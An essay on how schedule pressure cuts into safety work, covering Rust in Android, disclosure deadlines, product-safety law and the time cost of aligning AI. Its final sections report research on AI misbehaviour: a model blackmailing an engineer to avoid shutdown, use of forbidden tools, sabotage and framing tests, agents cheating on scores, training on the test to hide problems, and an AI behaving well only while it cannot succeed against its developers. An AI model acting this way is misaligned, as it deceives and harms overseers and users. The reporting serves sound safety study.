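Heartbleed was a memory-safety flaw, a bug that lets a program read or write memory it should not. In C and C++, programmers have to prevent these bugs themselves. If a program sets aside space for 100 bytes, someone sends it 150, and the programmer forgot to check the length, the extra 50 bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to take control of the program.

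Rust, a newer programming language, prevents most such mistakes automatically. Its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, rejects code that might use a piece of memory after giving it up. If the compiler can't determine the length of a piece of memory before the program runs, it adds a check that stops the program before it goes past the end. Programmers must run the compiler to produce a working program, even when a manager in a hurry has cancelled the code review.

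Google began using Rust for new parts of Android, its phone operating system, and left most of the old code in place. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they made up less than 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time in Google's latest figures, from November 2025.

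Total counts are a poor measure of the change's effect. Arghire (2026) reported an eightfold rise in patched vulnerabilities in a single month, across *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* and *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. Comparing flaws per line in the two kinds of code partly avoids this problem.

Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million. People have had much longer to search the older code, so the true gap is probably smaller. But even if Google had found only one in ten of the flaws in the Rust code, the rate would be 2 per million lines, still about 500 times lower.

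The one flaw was in the roughly 4 percent of Android's Rust code that programmers mark as "unsafe", which lets them do things the compiler can't verify. Google fixed it before any public release. Another Android protection would have stopped attackers from exploiting the flaw, and helped reveal it by turning a silent error into a crash. Rust doesn't prevent many other mistakes, such as giving a user access to the wrong account.

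Vander Stoep also reports that Rust saved time. Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and medium and large ones were about a quarter as likely to be rolled back. Google compared changes of similar size, and many of the same programmers worked in both languages. The programmers may still have chosen Rust for easier parts of the system, and the figures leave out the time spent learning Rust and preparing Android to support it.

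If the time savings are real, they remove the usual conflict between safety and speed. A safety measure that causes no delay is worth adopting even for a company that bears almost none of the harm from unsafe software. But a start-up with six months of money left might still avoid Rust if its programmers would need two of those months to learn it.

### Spare time and pacing

A manager who can't reduce the effort safety work takes can try to protect the time for it. One way is to leave part of the schedule unassigned as buffer time. If a 20-week project has four weeks of buffer and its features take three weeks longer than planned, the testers still get all the time they were promised.

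*Time to Change* (2002), by Nancy Staudenmayer, Marcie Tyre and Leslie Perlow, draws on three field studies of technology companies. People in these companies knew about long-standing problems but did nothing until some event broke the usual rhythm of work. The break freed time and other resources, and it convinced people that change was necessary. Microsoft's halt in 2002 probably did both. An employee who doubts a memo about priorities may find a month without new features more convincing.

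Adding buffer time to a schedule doesn't guarantee that it will be used for safety work. Michael Cusumano and Richard Selby described in *Microsoft Secrets* (1995) how Microsoft built buffer time into its schedules, but managers used it to absorb unexpected problems and late features. In 2002 the company had to stop development to deal with security. Kuutila and colleagues describe psychological research on "tunneling", the tendency of people who are short of time to give too much weight to immediate goals. A team in that state is likely to spend any spare week on the next delivery unless someone has reserved it for another purpose.

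Good pacing may reduce the harm from a tight schedule without adding any time. *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion?* (Likoebe Maruping and colleagues, 2015) reports that, among 111 project teams, those whose leaders actively managed time coped better with time pressure. Such leaders set intermediate deadlines, remind people of them, and leave room for problems. They may also do other things well, so pacing might not explain all of the benefit. The study measured overall team performance, so a team could have done well while neglecting security.

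Experience may help too. Kuutila and colleagues cite research in which professional accountants performed better under time pressure, while students performed worse. If programmers are similar, Microsoft's yearly security training could make their work less vulnerable to time pressure as well as more secure.

### Power to stop a release

A written policy achieves little if nobody can enforce it. Steve Orrin, chief technology officer of the security company Sanctum, told Network World that policies on secure programming usually "sit on a shelf gathering dust", and that pressure to ship sometimes makes code reviews less thorough. At Morton Thiokol, managers could overrule the engineers who objected to launching Challenger.

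People outside the product team, who had no features of their own to finish, carried out Microsoft's Final Security Review. Timing also mattered, because a reviewer who finds a serious weakness in the last week can only approve the product or delay it, whereas one who finds it four months earlier may get it fixed within the schedule. Lipner and Howard describe the review as more than a pass or fail test, because it also informed senior executives, whose support had made the earlier security pushes possible. The review's influence therefore depended partly on those executives continuing to care about its findings.

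*Secure Systems Development* describes a stricter rule that Microsoft adopted, called a bug bar. The team decides in advance which types of flaw are unacceptable, and code that contains one can't move to the next stage. This helps because the team sets the standard before it knows how late the project will be. A team three days from its release date has a strong reason to judge a flaw as less serious than it is.

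Google uses an "error budget" to decide when developers can release new features for its online services, as its engineers explain in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). If a service has a target of working 99.9 percent of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is 43 minutes of failure. While some of the budget remains, developers can release features as fast as they like. Once they have used it up, they stop and work on reliability until the service is back within its target. Developers who want to keep releasing features therefore have their own reason to test them. The book's evidence is the experience of Google's engineers, with no comparison to similar teams that had no such rule.

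An error budget protects only what it measures. Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys after the 2021 outage. Under a budget for outages, that decision would have looked right, because an old key causes no downtime unless someone steals it, and often none even then. A security version would need a different trigger for blocking new features, such as any signing key being more than a year old. Hidden design flaws are harder to include because nobody can count them until they are found.

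Executives can also suspend any of these rules when a release matters enough to them, unless the company has legal duties on product security. Reforms built into the product are harder to undo. Microsoft needed only one decision to stop replacing its keys, but Google would have to rewrite about five million lines of Android to give up Rust.

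## What law, liability and public disclosure changed

Unlike a company's own safety rules, outside pressure doesn't depend on executives' support. Outsiders can keep a product off the market until it meets a standard, publish its flaws on a fixed date, or make the company pay for harm. There are useful figures on the effects of publishing flaws, but several of the laws are too new to judge by results.

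### Who pays for cash-machine fraud

When a customer said that a thief had taken money from her account at a cash machine, US banks had to prove that she was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reported that banks in those three countries became careless until epidemics of fraud ended their complacency. US banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

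Liability seems to have done more than make banks spend more, since US banks bore more of it and did not spend the most. Anderson's explanation is that they spent more effectively. A bank has a reason to find out how a theft was done when it must cover the loss, but may prefer not to know when it can reject the claim.

The comparison covers only four countries, whose banks differed in other ways, and Anderson gave no figures for fraud or spending. It also has little to do with deadlines. Banks run cash machines for decades, so they have time to learn from their losses and enough money to pay for them. But a start-up with $5 million whose product does $500 million of harm can pay for at most 1 percent of it, even if the law makes the company liable for everything. Compulsory insurance could close part of that gap, because an insurer would charge more for a riskier product.

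The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends liability for software by counting it as a product, and covers anything that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injuries, damaged property and destroyed private data without proving that the maker was negligent. A maker can also be liable for failing to supply a security update needed to keep its product safe. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence, and may presume a defect where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. These powers should help victims who can't trace a harm to a particular design choice, but no court has had a chance to apply the new rules.

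### A date for publishing flaws

Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says its researchers had for more than a decade reported flaws privately and let vendors choose when to publish them. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team therefore began to set the publication date itself, normally 90 days after its report to the vendor.

In Austin's model, people under deadline pressure skip hidden work, such as fixing a flaw that customers don't know about. Setting a date for publishing the flaw makes any delay in fixing it visible, so deadline pressure instead gives people a reason to fix it.

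Schoen (2022) reports that vendors' average time to fix flaws found by Project Zero fell from about 80 days to 67 in 2019 and 52 in 2021. Much of the later improvement came from a mixed group of smaller vendors, and Schoen cautions that the team may have examined different products. For Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux, the average falls only from 68 days in 2019 to 62 in 2021 if each vendor's share of the reports is held at its 2019 level.

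Some of that speed may have come from delaying other repairs. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Fixing one flaw sooner by delaying another does not increase the total amount of safety work.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared publicly known flaws with flaws known only to the vendor. It found that disclosure raised the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

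That result may depend on the method. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had shared. In the raw figures, public flaws took longer to patch than private ones, perhaps because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the post concluded that private flaws took about 35 percent longer to patch.

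The post's interpretation of its model seems to be backwards. The model estimates how quickly patches appear, so a positive coefficient for private flaws means faster patching. If the post describes its variables correctly, vendors patched private flaws of average severity at 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Only the 2003 figure is consistent with the idea that publicity speeds up repairs, and the model fits the data poorly.

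### Shorter deadlines

Readers can check recent performance in two public trackers from Project Zero, *reporting transparency 2025* and *reporting transparency*. The table combines their data with the team's earlier totals. For 2026, it includes only flaws whose 90 days had run out by 3 November.

| When Project Zero reported the flaw | Flaws | Fixed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 85% |
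| June to December 2025 | 38 | about 65% |
| January to early August 2026 | 46 | 80% |

The recent samples are small, but they don't show vendors getting better at meeting the deadline. Six of the 46 flaws from 2026 still had no fix on 3 November, five of them in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones.

Vendors also seem to work towards the deadline. They fixed 40 of the flaws from 2026, 15 of them between day 70 and day 90 and only two between day 50 and day 69. This resembles the rush of drug approvals before FDA deadlines, although vendors shipped some of the 15 fixes together in one update.

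Silvanovich (2026) announced a stricter disclosure policy for Project Zero on 13 November in *Policy and Disclosure*. Project Zero used to give users another 30 days to install a fix before it published the details of a flaw. It now publishes them 90 days after reporting the flaw, whether or not a fix exists, and will cut the limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich's reason is that attackers can use AI to find the same flaws, and can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once.

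Vendors fixed 21 of the 46 flaws from 2026 within 60 days, including 15 within 30 days. If they got no faster, a 30-day limit would make about two thirds of such flaws public before a fix was ready. Vendors that work towards the date would probably speed up, but vendors warned Project Zero that some might stop trying to meet a limit they could not meet. They also feared having to fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones. Project Zero is shortening the limit in steps to give vendors time to improve.

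A shorter limit could also make the repairs worse. In Schoen's figures for 75 flaws in three web browsers, developers took an average of 9 days to publish the corrected code and another 37 days to release it to users. Much of any time saved would therefore have to come from testing and distribution, and testing is safety work too. Project Zero has seen patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw, but it doesn't report how often this happens or whether haste caused it.

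Volunteers have less room to speed up than Apple or Microsoft. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lucas Holt (2026), who maintains a small open-source project, objected to publishing vulnerabilities immediately, even when AI can write the fix. He would still need time to test the fix, and a release alone takes him a few hours. He didn't expect 90 days' notice, but he would like a few days.

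In August, GNOME (2026), which makes a free desktop for Linux, cut the maximum time it keeps reports of flaws private from 90 days to 30. It rejected immediate publication as unkind to maintainers who might feel they had to fix a flaw urgently. But long secrecy can slow repairs in a volunteer project, because outsiders sometimes offer a fix once they can read the report.

AI companies now set such deadlines for other people's software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that its deadline would fall from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic admits that this may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will supply patches where possible and agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. It also said that it had not yet published some serious flaws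 already past its existing deadline, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Vendors will feel less pressure from a deadline that the finder often extends.

### Rules that apply before sale

Disclosure deadlines mostly affect products that people already use. A rule that applies before sale can affect the first version. If every rival has to pass the same test, a company doesn't fall behind by taking the time to pass it.

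| Rule | What makers must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK rules on connected consumer products | Avoid shared default passwords, accept reports of flaws, and state how long updates will last | In force since 29 April 2024 |
| US rules on connected medical devices | Plan for flaws and updates, and list the software components | In force since 29 March 2023 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Tell the authorities about flaws under attack and severe incidents | In force since 11 September 2026 |
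| EU Cyber Resilience Act, design | Meet security requirements before sale and fix flaws afterwards | Due on 11 December 2027 |

Before the UK banned shared factory passwords, attackers used them to carry out large attacks. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying about 60 common factory logins. Under the UK rules, each device must have its own password or let its owner choose one. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to £10 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

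The ban is easy to enforce because an inspector can buy a doorbell camera and check its password. A hurried maker gains little time by ignoring the rule. But a camera with a unique password can still have many other flaws. Researchers could test whether the ban has reduced break-ins by comparing how often attackers take over cameras sold before and after April 2024. They would need to allow for age, since a newer camera has had less time to miss updates. A comparison with other countries could understate the effect, because a maker may sell the same improved camera everywhere.

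The US law on medical devices gives the FDA more power over the first version, because the agency can refuse an application that lacks the required security information. The FDA began using that power more widely in October 2023, after several months of generally working with companies to fill the gaps. The law requires makers to design a secure device and to plan how they will find and repair flaws after sale. Whether this makes devices safer depends on how closely the FDA checks the plans and whether companies carry them out.

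The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software from baby monitors to phone apps. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced the start of the act's reporting duties. According to the Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

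These duties set deadlines for reporting a flaw but not for repairing it, so a company that took four months to write a patch could meet all three. The reports go to the authorities rather than straight to the public, so they don't create the same pressure from customers as Project Zero's deadline.

The Act's design duties could do more for first versions. From December 2027, companies must release products with secure default settings and without known flaws that attackers can exploit. They must also fix flaws during a support period, normally at least five years. Most companies will be able to assess their own products, but some of the more sensitive types will need an outside check.

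In October, EU governments agreed on a position to streamline cyber reporting, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The agreement is a step towards changing the law, but it did not itself suspend the duties that began in September.

### When the maker pays for approval or does the checking

According to *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), the US National Security Agency tested computer systems for government buyers from 1985 to 2000, at taxpayers' expense. The agency had no reason to please the makers, but a test could take two or three years, and the approved products were always obsolete.

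European governments instead let vendors choose and pay commercial laboratories to evaluate their products. Vendors looked for laboratories that asked fewer questions, charged less or finished sooner. In theory, a laboratory that cut corners could lose its licence, but Anderson wrote that this never happened. The later international system, the Common Criteria, kept the same arrangement for most products. This did little to counter deadline pressure, because a company in a hurry could look for a laboratory that would work quickly.

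Testing laboratories do better when the people who bear the losses set them up. US insurers founded a joint laboratory in 1894 because they feared fires from electric lights. They had to pay for the fires, so they had reason to want honest tests. But such laboratories get much of their income from testing fees, and American ones have seemed reluctant to withdraw approval from locks and safes after burglars found better tools.

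Aircraft approval had a similar weakness before the 737 MAX crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, had let Boeing's engineers do much of its safety evaluation. After the first crash, the FAA told airlines to add a warning to the flight manual. Some US pilots complained about the aircraft, but the agency treated their complaints as a matter for airlines and did not examine them for wider dangers.

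In 2020, the FAA approved a redesign that addressed the specific fault. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and pushes the nose down with limited force. Pilots get new training. The agency also took over from Boeing the final inspection of each new 737 MAX.

In December 2020, Congress changed the aircraft approval process. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems like MCAS that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The agency must approve the company employees who do certification work on its behalf, and it can fine managers who interfere with them. These last two rules address schedule pressure directly by protecting employees whose work might delay a delivery.

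Congress and the FAA have since partly loosened both reforms. The 2020 law gave manufacturers two years before new airliners would need a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two further versions of the 737 MAX missed that deadline, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume some final approvals of individual aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

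Closer inspection also has limits. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing's workers had not put back the bolts that held it. By then, the FAA had been approving each new aircraft itself for more than four years. Fatal crashes are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that the new approval process works better.

Boeing's losses also show that liability does little to discourage a risk that managers have persuaded themselves is negligible. By March 2020, the company had lost $18.7 billion in sales and $60 billion in market value, according to *Assurance and Sustainability*. It had a strong financial reason to avoid the crashes, but it hadn't properly analysed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake.

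### What the rules cost

Certification can produce paperwork without making a device safer. Anderson described two hospital infusion pumps sold as the same model. To increase the dose, a nurse had to press "2" on one and "5" on the other. FDA engineers had about half a day to review each device, working from documents rather than the device itself. By comparison, Anderson's team had two person-weeks to evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops and houses.

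High fixed costs hurt small firms most. According to Anderson, a start-up selling hardware that protects encryption keys needed several million euros and several years to get through the Common Criteria. If a €3 million approval covers 1,000 devices, it adds €3,000 to the cost of each, compared with €30 for a large company that sells 100,000.

Established companies can use the rules against competitors. Smartcard makers pushed for a requirement that other makers of encryption hardware keep their development computers off the internet. Anderson thought this alone would not stop a capable attacker, and that the purpose was to hinder companies that rely on online tools.

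Certification can also get in the way of repairs. Common Criteria certification applies to a particular version of a product, and did not work well for products that receive security patches every month. A company then has to choose between the certified version and the one with fewer known flaws. The Cyber Resilience Act partly avoids this problem by requiring makers to repair their products.

Open-source developers object for a different reason. A volunteer who gives code away has no sales to pay for compliance. The Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive both exempt free software developed outside a business. The Act also places lighter duties on foundations that support open-source software for commercial use. But a company that sells a product containing a volunteer's code is responsible for the whole product, so it may still press the volunteer for fixes and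 documents.

The harm from delay is the hardest to see, because nobody can identify the people an earlier release would have helped. Suppose a new heart monitor would save 100 lives a year, and a security review delays it by six months. The delay leads to 50 deaths, so, counting only lives, the review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 50 deaths while the monitor is in use. A review that checked only the paperwork could cause the same delay and prevent hardly any deaths.

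## How much time aligning an AI adds

A tight deadline threatens alignment only if alignment takes time. The alignment tax is the extra time, extra money or lost performance involved in building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If a company could finish an AI model in 12 months without alignment work and in 13 months with it, the tax is one month. Estimates range from a few days to two years or more, partly because the people making them have very different systems in mind.

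### Yudkowsky's proposition

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In 2017 he proposed a lower limit on the time that aligning an AI adds. He compared two projects with access to the same ideas and discoveries and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The other hurries where it can, but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent, and produces an aligned advanced AI. Under his proposal, the careful project ordinarily needs at least 50 percent more serial time or two more years, whichever is less.

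Serial time is time spent on steps that have to follow one another, so hiring more people doesn't shorten it. If the corner-cutting project takes *T* years, the careful one takes at least

*T* + min(*T* ÷ 2, 2)

years. The last column of the table assumes that a rival has a 5 percent chance of finishing in any given month.

| Corner-cutting project | Careful project, at least | Chance that the rival finishes in the extra time |
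|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 26% |
| 2 years | 3 years | 46% |
| 4 years | 6 years | 71% |
| 10 years | 12 years | 71% |

Even the careful project in this comparison may fail almost three times in four. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue from the same year, a security expert applies the same two figures to a new kind of product that must withstand attack. She calls them "a very, very optimistic lower bound".

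Yudkowsky expects alignment to add time mostly for reasons a software manager would recognize. An aligned system has more parts, such as tools for monitoring the AI's reasoning and perhaps a second AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. Tests take longer, and more people have to approve each change. A careful team also has to turn down some fast solutions. It can't use a huge neural network for a task where it needs to follow the reasoning, and it can't rent Amazon's computers if it doesn't trust Amazon with the code. If people must approve every major action, the AI can't work faster than they can approve its actions.

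He also expects difficulties that nobody can name in advance, so a careful team has to strengthen everything. His example, the space shuttle's O-rings, is a poor one because engineers had found O-ring damage after earlier flights. A better example is computer vision, which researchers once gave to undergraduates as a summer project.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, listed concrete examples of these difficulties in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, written in July 2017. He imagined a team about a year from building an AI that could improve itself. In one example, the team wants an alarm that sounds when the AI has a certain kind of thought, but it can't read the AI's thoughts and has to rebuild much of the system. In another, the team forbids the AI to think about deceiving people, and the AI can then no longer ask its programmers useful questions. Soares warned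 that his examples were neither complete nor representative.

A list like this can't show how long the delay would be. It has 17 entries. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of happening, the team would have an 83 percent chance of meeting at least one, but if each had a 2 percent chance, that would fall to 29 percent. Nobody has a good way to choose between 10 percent and 2 percent.

### Checking the analogies

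Yudkowsky argued that strong safety demands normally add at least 50 percent to development time, and gave examples from other kinds of engineering. Cost figures exist for two of those examples or close equivalents.

He wrote that NASA produced almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. Maintaining the shuttle's flight software took one person for every 1,600 lines. If ordinary software cost a hundredth as much, one person on similar pay would maintain about 160,000 lines. Few teams manage that with a program they are still changing, so the factor of 100 is probably too high, but even a factor of five would be far above 50 percent.

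His other example was OpenBSD, whose developers he thought had spent much more than 50 percent extra time on each function. The closest figure is for the seL4 kernel. Building a similar kernel and proving it correct would take nearly four times as much work as just building it.

Both comparisons measure work, but the proposition is about serial time. Twelve people might finish six person-years of proof in six months if they could divide it up. Microsoft's security work on Windows Server 2003 can be measured in calendar time. The system came out 38 months after Windows 2000. Nine of those months were a delay for security, which added about 31 percent to the other 29. That is less than Yudkowsky's 50 percent, but Microsoft was also aiming for much less than near-perfection.

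The MIRI dialogue also includes an argument that no careful method can be the fastest, because a careless team can use the same method and skip the checks. This seems right, but the time saved by skipping them may be tiny. Google's programmers found that changes written in Rust spent less time in review than changes in C++. A careless team might well choose Rust too, just to save time, and would still get most of its protection against memory errors.

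### From a high cost to too little work

Even if Yudkowsky's figure is right, developers may still do enough alignment work. Most of his examples are of organisations that paid for safety. He noted that most of a rocket's cost goes into stopping it from exploding. Rocket companies pay this because a customer whose satellite has blown up will not come back.

But developers often skip protections that take little time. In the password experiments, adding secure storage took only a few hours, but most freelancers left it out unless the client asked for it.

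Even if aligning an AI adds a lot of time, the argument that haste will lead developers to underinvest in it needs three more premises. The developer must be under deadline pressure, so that extra months are expensive. Buyers must be unable to see the benefits of the work, or the harm from skipping it must fall on other people. And there must be nobody outside the company who can insist on the work.

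The earlier example of a company deciding whether to test for one more week shows how these premises fit together. The company shipped early if the expected cost of delay, *hV*, was greater than its share of the harm prevented, *sdL*. If customers will also pay an extra *W* for the better product, it ships early only if

*hV* > *sdL* + *W*

Delay cost that company $5 million. Because it bore 20 percent of the harm, testing saved it $2 million, so it shipped without testing. If customers would pay $4 million more for a tested product, testing would be worth $6 million to the company, which exceeds the cost of delay, and it would test. A rule that applied to every rival would instead remove most of the cost of delay.

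The security expert in the MIRI dialogue accepts part of this. She doesn't object to shipping a product with security holes if it handles no money or valuable data and can't hurt anyone, and she thinks the company should fix those bugs as they show up. Her complaint is about a start-up whose drones will carry other people's money. Its head is afraid that competitors will reach the market first, but he also can't imagine how anyone would trick his drones. More time wouldn't help him much, so the story is at least as good an example of ignorance as of haste.

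### Telling an AI what people value

In 2017, a large part of the extra work seemed likely to be value specification, which means conveying to an AI system, by rules, examples or training, what it should care about. In Yudkowsky's earlier illustration of the problem, someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The wisher also cared about her health and many other things that the wish left out. MIRI's researchers thought it implausible that anyone could write out such intentions in full, even for simple tasks, so they proposed that an AI should learn them from data, much as image programs learn to recognise cats.

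Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made this part of the problem look easier. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Its moral judgements were about as reliable as an average person's, and it gave them in plain text when asked. A developer could therefore use a model like it as a working description of what people value. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values, or that MIRI had ever expected AI not to understand them. One MIRI researcher he quoted admitted that neither they nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to have such good language skills so early.

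Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never thought it hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is making the AI want it, and that the complexity of human values matters because the AI's preferences have to match a complicated target. A con artist can know exactly what his victim values and use that knowledge to rob him. Another commenter asked how anyone could tell from the outside whether a model shares human preferences or only predicts them, and nobody in the exchange had a test that would settle it.

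Later experiments support the distinction between knowing and acting. In PropensityBench, AI models often used a tool they could identify as forbidden. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that was about to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The model noted that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and carried on.

Barnett's argument still matters for the schedule because training a model on a vast amount of human writing, which developers do to make it useful, also teaches it a great deal about human values. That removes most of one item from Yudkowsky's list of extra work. Developers still have to make the model act on what it knows and check that it does.

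### What alignment training costs now

OpenAI published one of the first figures in 2022, for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. The two main stages of that training used less than 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's original training. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. The added computing and the remaining loss in performance were both small, although the computing figure doesn't include the time people spent writing and ranking example answers.

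More recent work shows that the training itself can take very few resources once developers know what to train on. Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three fictional tests that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations only reduced the rate to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why the AI behaved well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1 percent.

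A set of examples with 3 million tokens, or word fragments, worked just as well as the larger set of 85 million. In these examples, a user with an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. The model trained on the smaller set also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. But the rate went back up to 19 percent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

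Most of the time went into finding a method that worked. Anthropic noticed the problem while training the Claude 4 models, which it released in May 2025, and first used the new methods in Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Holding back Claude 4 for the better fix might have delayed it by as long as six months, for one family of failures. Now that the method exists, the next model needs only the training. Aligning a model may therefore add a lot of time for the first developer to face a problem and little for everyone afterwards, including rivals who read the paper.

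The obvious shortcut for a company in a hurry is to train its model on the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that this lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving the model's results on their broader checks. They consider it risky because it hides the evidence of a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

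Seven months later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) still described alignment training at Anthropic as something that "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside AI models, gives a second reason to expect alignment to take more time. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who check a model by reading that reasoning may miss more. This is a milder form of the problem Soares imagined, in which a team wants an alarm for certain thoughts but can't read them.

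*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that alignment training generalises better if models are first trained on documents about their intended values. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This gives developers a useful new tool, but it also means they can't infer a model's values from its alignment training examples alone.

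### Letting AI do the work

AI agents could reduce the alignment tax further by doing alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave each team of five agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten failures in a small model, such as deception, flattery or invented facts. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared their results. The teams reduced all ten failures, and the best methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, so performance fell little, at least in those areas.

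On seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, but the comparison was uneven because only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, excluding the computing for the experiments, while one person working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

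In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, it found roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sixty hours is less than 2 percent of a six-month schedule. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures.

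These results are far from 50 percent extra time, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's proposition, which concerns a superintelligence. They also depend on quick tests. Each agent tried about 30 methods in 48 hours. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked alone for three days, 30 tries in a row would take three months. Chen and colleagues expect slow tests to become a problem, and think alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Agents also need monitoring, since the researchers caught cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

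### What customers notice

Customers want much of what alignment provides, which is the best reason to doubt that companies will skimp on it. People who compared answers in 2022 preferred those from a small version of InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. A business won't keep paying for an AI agent that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files. Work that prevents these failures is closer to a feature than to safety work, as encryption is when a company advertises it.

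Demand of this kind probably explains much of the progress so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who writes as evhub, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones.

But customers don't want every kind of alignment equally. Among the ten failures Chen and colleagues studied, invented facts annoy paying customers, who will complain or leave. A model that reveals private information may harm someone who has never used it. Flattery may even help sales, since many people like to hear that they are right. Buyers can't easily notice successful deception.

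Rare failures are harder still for customers to notice. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A business that gives it 10,000 tasks has a 1 percent chance of seeing this happen, so it would pay little more for a model without the flaw. But if people give the model 100 million tasks a day, it causes about 100 disasters daily. The developer would have to run about 3 million realistic tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one before release. With failures this frequent, the developer would at least hear about them soon after release and could start fixing the model.

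Some situations can't be tested safely at all. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, separates "safe inputs" from "dangerous inputs", meaning situations where an AI that turned against its developers could succeed. Customers see good behaviour on safe inputs, and tests can measure it, but it is only indirect evidence of behaviour on dangerous ones, because an AI with bad goals would also have a reason to behave well while it had no chance of succeeding. Buyers can't see the benefit of good behaviour on dangerous inputs until it is too late, and most of the harm from bad behaviour there would fall on people who bought nothing. The premise about buyers and bystanders clearly holds for this part of alignment.

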